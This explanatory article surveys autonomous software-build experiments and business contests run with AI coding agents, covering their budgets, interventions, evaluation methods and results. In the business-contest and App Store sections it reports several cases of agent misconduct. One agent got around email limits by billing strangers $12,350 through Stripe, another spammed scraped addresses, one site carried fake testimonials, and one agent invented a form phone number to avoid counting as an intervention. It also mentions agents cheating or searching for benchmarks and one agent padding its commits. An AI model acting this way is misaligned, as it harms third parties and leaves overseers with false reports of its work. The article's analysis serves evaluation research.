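# Can coding agents build usable products on a fixed budget? How autonomous-build experiments are run and judged

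## What is an autonomous-build experiment?

An autonomous-build experiment is a test in which one or more AI coding agents must produce a whole application from a written brief, within a budget and with little or no human help. AI companies, university groups and individual programmers all run them. Ordinary coding tests show whether an agent can write correct code, while these experiments test the broader ability to deliver software that a person can use.

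Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described one example in an engineering post about long-running agents. An engineer typed one sentence, "Build a fully featured DAW in the browser using the Web Audio API", and left the software to work. (A DAW, or digital audio workstation, is a program for composing, recording and mixing music.) A planning agent expanded the sentence into a full product specification. A building agent then wrote the program, which took over two hours, and a testing agent tried it and listed what was missing. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and there were no synthesizer knobs or drum pads. The building agent revised the program, and the testing agent found more gaps, including a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound. After about four hours and $124, the engineer had a browser-based music program with a working mixer and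 arrangement view, and made a short piece of music by typing requests to its built-in assistant. The engineer said the program was far from professional software.

The *model* in this run was Claude Opus 4.6. A language model by itself only produces text. To create files, run commands and use a browser, it needs a *harness*, the program that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and restarts. The model and harness together make a *coding agent*, which can keep working on a task without a person at each step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of both, and the harness can make a large difference. Before the music studio, the same engineer had asked an older model, Opus 4.5, for a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with the planner, builder and tester. With the single agent, the game characters appeared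 on screen but didn't respond to anything. TheFULL setup with the planner, builder and tester produced a playable game, but it cost $200 and took six hours, compared with $9 and twenty minutes for the single agent, according to a summary by the blogger yx-yan.

The engineer's sentence was the *brief*, the instructions for what to build. An open brief like this one leaves features and design to the agent, while a specification fixes them. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex an empty project folder and a detailed specification for a design tool. Codex worked for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens (the word fragments companies count to measure and bill model use) and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Choi called the result real and testable, but "not perfect or production-ready".

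A *budget* is a limit on a run, in dollars, tokens, steps or hours. The $124 above is what one attempt cost, not a limit on it. We can't tell from that figure what the agent would have done with a budget of $50 or $500.

A *run* is one agent's attempt at one brief, from an empty folder to the final product, and its *log* is the record of everything the agent read, wrote and ran. Readers can find things in the log that they can't see in the product alone, and *Transect* (2026) mentions discarded strategies, recoveries from mistakes and attempts to game the test. Logs can be hard to read because a long run can produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens.

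### The choices behind every experiment

Whoever sets up such an experiment has to decide who competes, what the brief contains, what the agents may spend, who may help, when a run stops and who judges the product. Two projects from autumn 2026 made very different choices on nearly all of these.

*AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes a one-person project. Rašić, a programmer, had tested new models for about a year and a half with a one-sentence request for a small game. The newest models can now do this easily, so in October Rašić asked Claude for a complete web browser, with its own engine for displaying pages and running their scripts. *GameAnything* (2026), by contrast, is a formal comparison of agents that build games.

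| | Anthropic's music studio | Rašić's browser | *GameAnything* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | One model in one harness | One model family in one harness | Nine pairs of model and harness |
| What the brief contains | One sentence | A list of websites that must work, plus ground rules such as no copying from existing browsers | The same instructions and reference material for everyone |
| What they may spend | $124 was the final cost | Whatever is left each week of a $100-a-month subscription | 120 minutes |
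| Who may help | Nobody | The owner, on what the product should do but not on technical matters | Nobody |
| When it stops | After the last round of testing and fixes | No end date | At 120 minutes at the latest |
| Who judges | The testing agent, then the engineer | The owner, by daily use | Evaluators separate from the building agents |

Each of these decisions changes what the result means. *GameAnything* left every harness with its default prompts, tools and settings, so a model's high score may be partly due to the harness it was paired with. Briefs for automatic scoring tend to specify details that no customer would mention. *SaaSBench* (2026), a set of business-software tasks, starts the agent in an empty folder but dictates the port, the database and three user accounts so that the checks can log in. In contrast, some of the requirements documents in *ICAE-Bench* (2026) are deliberately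 vague, and the agent has to question a simulated user before it starts to code.

Some experimenters set no budget. In *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), the agents had unlimited tokens, turns and time. This setup is reasonable for testing what agents can build but poorly suited to measuring the resources they need. With no time limit, the agent also chooses when to stop. Anthropic saw some models finish early when, by their own estimate, they were nearing the limit of their working memory.

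An *intervention* is any human action during a run that changes what the agent can do or know. It need not involve technical advice, which makes help hard to identify. Rašić gave no such advice, and answered Claude's occasional technical questions by telling it to do whatever it recommended. But in the first days Claude set many sub-agents to work in parallel, they edited the same files, and the project looked close to collapse. Rašić then ordered Claude to use one agent on one task at a time, and the work went smoothly from there. That order was an intervention, and probably a decisive one.

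With enough human help, a build becomes joint work between people and agents. OpenAI describes a product with a million lines of code that its agents wrote from an empty repository under the motto "Humans steer. Agents execute." The engineers designed the agents' working environment, specified what they wanted and built the feedback loops. The project is good evidence about teams that work with agents, but much weaker evidence about agents working alone.

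### Benchmarks and open-world evaluations

Most published figures on coding ability come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, the agent gets a problem report from a popular Python project and has to repair the code. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks. Anthropic reports that models' scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. But in these tasks, someone else has already chosen the design, written the tests and got the program running.

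An autonomous build can itself be a benchmark, which tests whether an agent can make a whole product. *VISTA* (2026) distinguishes itself from earlier suites, in which agents only operated existing websites, by requiring agents to build and launch the application under test. The harder tasks in *ProjDevBench* (2026) provide no starting code, and the score combines automatic execution with a code review.

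*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because test tasks leak into training data. Sandboxes also leave out many of the complications of real work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes logs in which agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

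A score can also understate ability, because an agent that could do the job may still fail by accident, for example by getting stuck on a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. On the benchmark that Ruby on Rails (2026) reports for its web framework, Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security hole because of how the bug report was worded. Anthropic spent about $20,000 when its researcher Nicholas Carlini had Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), which is too expensive to repeat across hundreds of tasks. An average over many cheap attempts doesn't measure what an agent can do at its best. None of these arguments shows how much a score overstates or understates ability, so there is no rule for correcting a score of 80% up or down.

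What Kapoor and colleagues want alongside benchmarks is the *open-world evaluation*: a long, realistic task, run once or a few times, which people assess largely by reading what the agent did. They mark it out by five dimensions:

- Openness: does the agent work among live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox?
- Length: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on each other?
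- Number of tasks: is there one task, or a handful that somebody can inspect closely, or a large suite?
- Human intervention: may people step in when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
- Method of evaluation: does the verdict rest mainly on a close reading of the logs, or on one number averaged over many runs?

No single dimension determines whether an experiment is open-world. Carlini's compiler counts as open-world although the agents worked in a sandbox. The team's own first experiment, which took a simple app through Apple's App Store review, is open-world on every dimension. Rašić's browser is also near the open-world end, though it was judged by daily use rather than logs. *GameAnything* is near the other end.

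Kapoor and colleagues concede that other groups can rarely reproduce such a run exactly, that permitted human help makes it harder to tell the agent's work from the human's, and that no reading of a log hundreds of millions of tokens long will catch everything.

### When is a product usable?

A *usable product* is software that its intended user can start and use for its main purpose without repairing it. Experiments differ a lot in how much of this they check. Usability can be divided into steps, and a product can fail any step after passing the previous ones.

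1. **It starts.** *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of app building for the OpenHarmony operating system, builds the agent's project, installs the app and launches it before checking what it does. That separates a project that never built from an app that ran and misbehaved.
2. **Its main function works.** Anthropic's cheaper game maker opened and looked reasonable, and failed here. *AgentSWE* (2026) has coding agents build other agents and then puts those to work. In one setting, 20 of 60 such trials delivered no valid result, six of them because the product rejected its input before making a single call to a model.
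3. **A stranger can install or reach it.** An agent tests its work on the machine where it built it. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), where agents set up software tasks rather than applications, a stage that had worked in the agent's own container (a sealed-off copy of a computer's software) failed in a fresh one in 108 of 198 cases. The usual reason was something the agent had installed or left behind.
4. **It survives ordinary and hostile use.** For *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), a person restarted each product, a shared board for team meetings, to see whether its data were still there. Hostile use is a harder test. Outside programmers found security weaknesses in an agent-assisted rewrite of the web framework Next.js that covered 94% of the original's functions, as Kapoor and colleagues note.
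5. **Somebody can change it later.** Carlini's compiler hit a ceiling at around 100,000 lines, where bug fixes began to break features that had worked. Rašić's browser has about 400,000 lines, not counting tests, and has given no maintenance trouble so far, though Claude is the only one who has ever looked at the code.
6. **Somebody wants it.** Rašić opens links in the browser every day, which makes one satisfied user. Most experiments stop well short of this step.

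The definition of a usable product includes the first two steps, and also the third if the intended user is someone other than the experimenter. The music studio clearly passed the first. Whether it passed the second depends on which features a "fully featured" studio must have, which the open brief did not specify.

### Three questions in one experiment

It takes very different amounts of evidence to establish whether any agent can build the product at all, how often an agent succeeds, and which agent is better. Readers often take a single build as the answer to all three questions.

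One successful run is enough to show that an agent can build a usable product, provided the log confirms that the agent did the work. A failed run shows very little, because the agent might have succeeded with a bigger budget or a better harness. Even a long string of failures is ambiguous. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

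Measuring how often an agent succeeds requires repeated runs. *Agent-Native by Design* ran each combination of application and programming approach three times, in fresh sessions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and found that performance varied substantially from run to run. The result also depends on whether an agent must succeed in every run or only one. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed in all three of three runs only about 42% of the time (0.75³), but at least once in three about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). An agent with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. If its owner publishes only the success, readers can't distinguish it from an agent that rarely fails.

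Deciding which agent is better takes the most evidence, since it requires success rates for at least two agents under the same brief, budget and rules on help. Kapoor and colleagues warn that with only a few runs each, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. Steyer (2026), in *Loop Engineering with Super Mario and Twelve AI Coding Agents*, had twelve agents each make the same addition to a small game once, and declined to call the outcome a leaderboard. *GameAnything* also allows one attempt per task, but it uses a set of tasks, so bad luck on one game can offset good luck on another. Its results give some basis for ranking the agents on the whole set, but they don't measure how reliably any agent would build a particular game if asked again.

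## What happened when several agents each got money and an open brief?

On 20 April 2026, seven coding agents each got $100, an empty code repository and twelve weeks to build a business that makes money. Joske Vermeulen, who writes about AI coding tools, organised the contest and called it the $100 AI Startup Race. Each agent had to pick its own product, name and market, write the code, put the site online and look for customers. All seven had a website up by the end of the first week, but none had earned any money after 22 days.

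Vermeulen documented the race in unusual detail, including many problems with its setup. The race is good evidence of what agents produce when nobody tells them what to build, but it doesn't reliably show which agent is best.

### The rules and the money

Vermeulen explained in *I'm Giving 7 AI Coding Agents $100 Each to Build a Startup* that the $100 was for domains, services and tools. Model access was separate and cost roughly $18 to $25 a month for each agent, or $50 to $70 over twelve weeks. An agent that spent its full $100 would therefore cost about $160 in total.

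Vermeulen's accounts of the money are inconsistent. In *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results*, Vermeulen counted $70 spent out of the combined $700 and included model costs in that figure, although the rules had excluded them. The inconsistency matters for working out what each product cost, but it made little difference to the agents, since a total of $70 can't have used up any agent's $100.

Working time was much scarcer than money. In Vermeulen's *I Gave 7 AI Agents $100 Each to Build Startups*, a script on a rented server started each session by fetching the agent's latest code, reading the notes the agent had left itself, building a prompt from them and launching the harness. The agent then worked for 30 minutes, and the script published the result.

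The agents carried only their saved notes from one session to the next, so a misplaced note could lose a day's work. Kimi, the agent running on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, spent its first session on a tool for analysing log files, but saved everything in a subfolder where the script didn't look. In the next session it found no notes, treated the day as day one and started a different product, a tool for comparing database structures. Vermeulen pointed out in *AI Startup Race Day1 Recap* that nothing crashed and no error appeared.

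Agents could also ask for human help with things that software can't do alone, such as buying a domain or opening an account with the payment company Stripe. The agent wrote its request in a particular file, the script turned the file into a ticket, and Vermeulen answered it. Each agent could use at most one hour of Vermeulen's time per week. The agents filed 67 requests in the first week. Claude used 55 of its 60 minutes on two requests and got its whole infrastructure connected. Gemini wrote its requests in the wrong file for 28 sessions, so nobody saw them.

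### What the agents built

The table combines the week 1 scoreboard with the standings a week later, from *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results*. A commit is a saved change to the code.

| Agent | Product after week 1 | Commits | Pages | Own domain | Payments set up | Place in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | SchemaLens, compares database structures | 152 | 63 | Yes | No | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Spyglass, reports on a company's competitors | 187 | 64 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
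| Xiaomi | APIpulse, tools for developers who use outside services | 134 | 76 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Claude | PricePulse, tracks competitors' prices | 156 | 60 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Codex | NoticeKit, privacy notices under EU data law | 183 | 35 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| GLM | FounderMath, calculators for startup founders | 33 | 22 | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Gemini | LocalLeads, search marketing for local firms | 182 | 444 | No | No | 7 |

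All seven agents built their sites from plain HTML and JavaScript, without the frameworks that professional web developers normally use. That was probably wise, because in a test round before the race, Gemini had chosen the framework Next.js, spent five days on deployment errors and never got a site online.

All seven agents got a product online, which is impressive but needs some qualification. DeepSeek's first attempt ran for 24 sessions over four days, and its site returned a "page not found" error. It got a product online only after Vermeulen deleted its work and restarted it with a newer model. Before the race, Vermeulen had also dropped an eighth candidate, Qwen, because it filed duplicate requests and stalled for 25 hours in the test rounds. A person bought the domains and supplied the payment keys. The race does show that most of these agents could choose a simple web product and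 publish it within a day or so, with a little help on purchases and accounts.

It is harder to tell whether the products were usable, because Vermeulen's weekly reports mostly count pages, commits and features, and don't describe strangers trying each product for its main purpose. Some parts clearly worked, such as the three calculators GLM had on the first day and the checkout in DeepSeek's second attempt. But by the second week Claude's site carried fake testimonials, which a count of features wouldn't reveal.

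The volume figures are close to useless. Of Gemini's 444 pages, 412 were blog posts. By the end of week 2, 490 of Codex's 557 commits had only updated timestamps. In sessions with a cheaper model, Codex checked an empty inbox, changed "20:11" to "20:12" in ten status files and saved the change. It built real features in its sessions with the stronger model. The session counts are also unreliable, since the week 1 report gives Gemini 14 sessions in its scoreboard and more than 30 in its text.

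The user figures aren't much more reliable. Vermeulen credited GLM with 12 real users after the first week and the other agents with none. But GLM had installed Google Analytics, which counts visitors, and Vermeulen said no other agent had, so the other products may have had visitors nobody counted. Calling the 12 people "users" also overstates what they did, which was to visit a free site and try something on it.

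### What differed besides the model

Every agent started with the same prompt. Almost everything else varied, and Vermeulen called the playing field "deliberately uneven".

Most models ran in their own company's harness, while GLM ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both started in the Aider harness, without web search. Vermeulen suspects this is why their first ideas, a name generator and a tool for viral waiting lists, were in such crowded markets. Working time also differed. Gemini had eight sessions a day, while GLM's $18-a-month plan ran out on a Thursday and left it idle for three days. Claude ran on Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models, so its result doesn't show what the company's best model could have done.

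Vermeulen changed the setup during the race, and the biggest change was restarting DeepSeek on day 4 with a different model. Over the next three days, the new agent made 187 commits, built 64 pages and connected a database and a payment system. It also filed four help requests on its first day, whereas its predecessor had filed none. Vermeulen wrote that "the only change was the model" and concluded that model quality was the biggest variable in the race.

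That conclusion doesn't follow, because according to the same report, Vermeulen also replaced Aider with another harness, OpenCode. Aider had caused part of the trouble by turning some of the old model's editing instructions into file names, even though the model wrote them in the format Aider expects. The new agent also began with an empty folder, while the old one had been building on a broken site. Xiaomi also got a new model and a new harness at the same time, and made 42 commits in its first session afterwards. In both cases, either the model or the harness could explain most of the improvement.

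A week later Vermeulen concluded the opposite, that the prompt matters more than the model. On day 9 every agent's prompt had gained the lines "You are the CEO/CTO/CMO" and "Week 2 of 12, 10 weeks left". Kimi, DeepSeek, Claude and Xiaomi then shifted to finding customers, but Codex, GLM and Gemini didn't.

But the same shift may have another cause. *AI Startup race* (2026), a day-11 update on the contest, describes another new line in the prompt, which told agents to keep only the last three days of their progress notes in full. Codex's notes, which it read in full at the start of every session, shrank from 645 kilobytes to 5 kilobytes within 24 hours. Claude had spent 20 sessions confirming that all its systems were stable. After the notes were shortened, it filed a help request and built 15 pages in two sessions. Four agents asked for help with publicity within a day, which the update links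 to the shorter notes.

The agents got two new instructions at nearly the same time, and Vermeulen credited each instruction with much the same change in behaviour. Both explanations are plausible. Separating them would require giving some agents only the new job title and others only the shorter notes.

These changes were interventions in the sense used above, even though nobody touched the code. In the first days the organiser had promised readers of *I gave 7 AI agents $100 each to build a startup* (2026) that there would be "no guardrails mid-experiment", but kept that promise for only about a week. The decision is understandable, since people would have learned little from watching an agent update timestamps for ten more weeks. Still, by the end of the second week the agents were working under different instructions from the ones they started with.

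### Why the ranking says little about the agents

After two weeks, Vermeulen awarded gold, silver and bronze to Kimi, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Revenue was supposed to count most in the final score, but no agent earned any, so it couldn't separate them. The rules gave revenue 25 points out of 100 and a community vote 20, but in the comments under the day 1 report, revenue had risen to 30 and points for a complete product and a viable business had replaced the vote.

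Kimi's first place owed a lot to one post on Reddit's forum for the database PostgreSQL. Readers asked four technical questions, and Kimi shipped a change in response to each. This was probably the best thing any agent did in the race, since it is the one clear case of an agent improving its product in response to real people. But the agents couldn't easily reach such people by themselves. Reddit removes posts from new accounts, and a human operator handled publicity for all seven agents. If a moderator had deleted the post, Kimi would have lost this feedback even though its code was just as good.

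By contrast, Vermeulen said after the first week that GLM had the best outcome of any agent, because of its 12 visitors. A week later it had fallen to sixth, with a finished product but little publicity.

The standings therefore reflect at least how well an agent builds, how well it finds customers (with a person's help), and how lucky it was. Each agent also had only one full attempt, apart from the restarts. Steyer declined to rank twelve agents that had all done the same small job, and there is more reason not to rank these seven, because they were building different products. A calculator for founders and a service that monitors competitors differ in difficulty, number of possible customers, and what those customers would pay.

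The race was due to end in mid-July 2026, but a final result is hard to find. As of 26 May, the newest article on Vermeulen's list, *AI Startup Race Series' Articles*, was from 12 May. That article, Vermeulen's *We Offered 7 AI Agents $50 For Their Startups*, reports that no product had a paying customer after 22 days.

In a surprise test, an anonymous buyer offered each agent $50 for everything it had made, and the agents had to answer with at least 500 words of reasoning. Six refused, and Codex made a counter-offer of $2,500. Claude wanted at least $5,000 and projected 40 paying customers by week 12. DeepSeek put the cost of replacing its work at about $19,000, counting each of its 83 blog posts at $100. Vermeulen concluded that the agents valued their products by the effort that went into them and ignored the lack of demand. That may be right, but Vermeulen had also told them two weeks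 earlier that they were chief executives, and playing that role may have made them less willing to sell for $50.

### Later contests for real money

Two contests in the second half of 2026 used newer models and larger sums. In both, the goal itself was profit, and building software was only one way to make it.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 in a bank account, an unlocked Mac mini and 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The group's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a similar, earlier trial with one agent and an existing iPhone app. The agent made several sound changes to the code, then spent most of its 24 hours searching for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

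The seven-model contest also ended with no revenue, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents made 27,053 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or opening a page) and attracted 11 genuine visitors. As under Vermeulen's rules, the money in the account didn't have to cover the cost of running the models. That cost was about $2,800 in all, or $400 per agent, more than each agent had to spend.

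Several agents put far more effort into selling than building. Grok set up a CV-rewriting service and emailed job seekers whose addresses it had collected from the technology forum Hacker News. One recipient started a public thread to complain. Qwen 3.8 built a paid service that audits code in public repositories, sent free reports to the repositories' owners, and ran into limits on its outgoing email. It then noticed that Stripe emails invoices to customers, so it got around the limits by using Stripe to bill strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

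Qwen's audit tool seems to have worked for at least one programmer, who used it and, in exchange for a free audit, posted that it was useful. So this run may have produced usable software even though it failed badly as a business, which wouldn't show up in an experiment that records only revenue.

The other contest, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is the best designed of the three for comparing models, because each model got five attempts. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages, the tactic behind most of the trouble in the Bottleneck Labs contest. Agents had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

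All 15 businesses lost money. The averages below follow from the losses that Andon Labs lists for each business.

| Model | Sales, five businesses together | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

Astra ranked first on profit without selling anything. Faisal notes that it spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, so it had less to lose. All three models lost money, and an agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have ranked above them. Claude finished second but made 11 of the 12 sales, which is better evidence that somebody wanted what it offered. Profit is a sensible goal for a company over several years, but ranking agents by profit over three days mostly rewards low spending.

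The five attempts also show how much one model's results can vary. Astra's worst business lost more than four of Claude's five businesses did. If Andon Labs had given each model a single business, as Vermeulen and Bottleneck Labs did, the models' ranking could easily have been different.

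## How far have large single builds got?

The products in the business contests were small, and the hard part was finding customers. Other experimenters had agents build a single, much harder piece of software, and spent from about $900 to $20,000 or more on it. Agents have produced a compiler that can build the Linux kernel, a browser that displays real web pages, and an operating system. Outside users have found serious faults in the compiler and the browser.

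All the builds in the table date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have since surpassed the ones used. The defects therefore show what agents couldn't do then, and newer models may no longer produce some of them.

| Product | Date | Agents | Cost of running the models | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | February | 16 Claude agents | Just under $20,000 | Wrote tests and changed the harness as problems appeared |
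| Web browser | January | Up to about 2,000 GPT-5.2 agents | $10,000 to $50,000, by an outside estimate | Developed the harness and prompts beforehand, gave no directions during a run |
| Rewrite of Next.js | February | Claude in the OpenCode harness | About $1,100 | Worked alongside the agent |
| Operating system | May | A few dozen Gemini agents | $916.92 | Supplied a prompt of many thousands of lines |
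| iPhone app | Early 2026 | One Claude agent | About $1,000 | Stepped in five times |

### A C compiler for $20,000

The best documented of these builds is the compiler, which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents had to write it from scratch in the programming language Rust, without outside code. It had to be compatible with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Carlini decided a few points of the design in advance but left the methods to the agents.

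Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked at the same time, each in its own container without internet access. Whenever an agent finished a session, a short script started a new one with the same prompt. To claim a task, an agent saved a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. No agent managed the others. Most agents took the next obvious problem, while a few had standing jobs such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. Over two weeks the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million.

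Claude wrote the code, but Carlini did a lot of work on the tests and the harness, some of it in response to problems during the build. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

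Both changes were interventions, although Carlini gave no advice on how to write a compiler. The first was probably decisive, since the sixteen agents had been getting no more done than one would have. It also depended on having GCC to check against, and few software projects have a finished, correct version of the product to use in this way.

The result was a compiler of about 100,000 lines. According to Carlini, it can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, as well as the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites for C compilers.

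Carlini also reported defects in the compiler. On ordinary PC processors, Linux limits the code for one early stage of startup to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced over 60, so it hands that part to GCC. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The programs Claude's compiler produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to get Claude to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed.

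Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same task. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real project. The next version of the model produced one that compiled Linux. Some of the improvement may have come from the harness, which Carlini was also developing.

### A browser from hundreds of agents

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, wanted to find out how many agents could work together on one project. Its engineer Wilson Lin chose a web browser as the test because browsers are very complex but have detailed public specifications, and anyone can see whether a page looks right.

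The first attempts at coordination failed, as Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. All the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which they locked while using it. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Lin removed the locks, but then the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult problems. Dividing the agents into roles worked. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without talking to one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Carlini's sixteen agents had managed with equal status and a similar way of claiming tasks, so a hierarchy may only become necessary with more agents, or with a different model or harness.

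The main FastRender run lasted close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. About 2,000 agents were working at the peak, according to an interview in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Once a run had begun, Lin could stop it but couldn't direct the agents. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) likewise reports a week without human intervention.

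That is accurate for the run, but Lin had started the project in November and needed "extensive experimentation" with the prompts before the agents worked together well. The week of autonomous work came after a long period of human work on the harness, and the cost of the final run alone would not include the earlier attempts.

Even the cost of the final run is unclear. Lin gave no dollar figure. Kapoor and colleagues put the browser's token use at about 3 billion and its cost at $10,000 to $50,000, but Lin wrote of "trillions of tokens". A screen that Lin showed Willison suggests that 3 billion is much too low. The screen was from a later session, but it showed that a single group of agents, working only on the code for page styling, had read 12.9 billion tokens and written 0.5 billion in 46 hours.

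In the interview, Lin's browser displayed Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page, all usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work, because one agent had switched it off while others were still writing its engine.

The agents also added outside libraries to the browser, including one that calculates where page elements go, so it wasn't built entirely "from scratch". One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine so it could continue its task before the other agents finished theirs. Lin said the instructions had never specified how much the agents should write themselves, so the instructions were partly at fault.

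### A web framework for $1,100

In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to rewrite the web framework Next.js in about a week. The new version, called vinext, runs on an existing build tool named Vite. It reportedly covered 94% of the functions of Next.js, prepared websites for release 4.4 times as fast, and produced files 57% smaller.

This is weak evidence for autonomous building. Kapoor and colleagues classify the human role as collaborative, meaning that a person worked with the agent rather than just setting it up. They add that Next.js already had thorough tests, and that Vite and one of its extensions supplied much of the functionality. The $1,100 therefore paid for a new layer between two mature pieces of software, and doesn't include the time of the engineer who helped. It may still have been a bargain for Cloudflare, but it doesn't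 show what a framework would cost if an agent had to design one alone.

### Google's operating system

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt. The build used 2.6 billion tokens and cost $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues raised four main objections to the announcement.

Google disclosed halfway through its post that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. It didn't report how many attempts it took to write the prompt or how specific the instructions were. The agents also worked in a harness with specialised roles, which Google may have tailored to this task. It is therefore hard to know how much of the success came from the model rather than the preparation.

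Rabanser and colleagues also found it unclear what Google counted as human help. Google wrote that the final run needed "no additional guidance or corrections from a human", but didn't define those terms. Its software could stop and restart agents that got stuck, and Google didn't make clear whether a person also restarted, approved or fixed anything. The published run was at least the second attempt, because the agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier one and the team had then added safeguards and run the task again.

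Another problem is that the model may have copied existing code, since small operating systems are a common student project and many are available online. Google mentioned this risk but didn't report comparing the code with existing systems or searching the logs for copying. Even without direct copying, the model may have relied on systems it had seen in training, which would make the task easier than building something new.

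Finally, Google released only a short video and its own description, not the prompt, code or logs. This is the most serious objection, because outsiders could have used the missing material to investigate the other objections.

Rabanser and colleagues still concluded that the build adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. A reader commenting on their essay objected that this doesn't follow, since they had just shown how little anyone outside Google knows about how the result was produced. The reader has a point, because if we don't know how often the agents got stuck or who helped them when they did, the announcement adds very little to the evidence from Carlini's compiler, where the code is public and the human work is described in detail.

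Rabanser and colleagues did praise Google for publishing exact cost and token figures. Carlini's agents used about 2.14 billion tokens to build the compiler, slightly fewer than Google's used to build the operating system, but cost over twenty times as much. The compiler cost about $9.35 per million tokens and the operating system about $0.35. Google's build was therefore cheaper mostly because its tokens were cheaper, and its low cost doesn't show that its agents needed less work to finish.

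### An app in the App Store

The compiler and browser projects tested programming. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to test the other work of releasing software, such as arranging accounts, filling in forms and passing a review that the developer doesn't control. In the first experiment of their project CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

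The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The team told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand off tasks such as CAPTCHAs. They first did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model costs.

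In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app for review. This cost about $25. Apple approved the app ten days later.

Nearly all the rest of the roughly $1,000 total went on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the harness to wake the agent every five minutes, instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. At first this cost $35 an hour, which would have come to about $8,400 over ten days. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to sub-agents and began keeping shorter memory files, and the cost fell to $3 an hour. The $1,000 is therefore a poor guide to the price of building an app, since it includes checks that a simple script could have done for almost nothing.

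People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to the set-up. For example, Apple blocks software from approving certain security dialogs, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find the login details for the Apple account, which the team had already provided. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key and carried on without logging in.

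The team also noticed later, from the logs, that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged this, because they had told the agent that unnecessary requests would count against it. That seems likely, and it is a weakness of counting interventions, since the agent avoided a sixth by making up the number.

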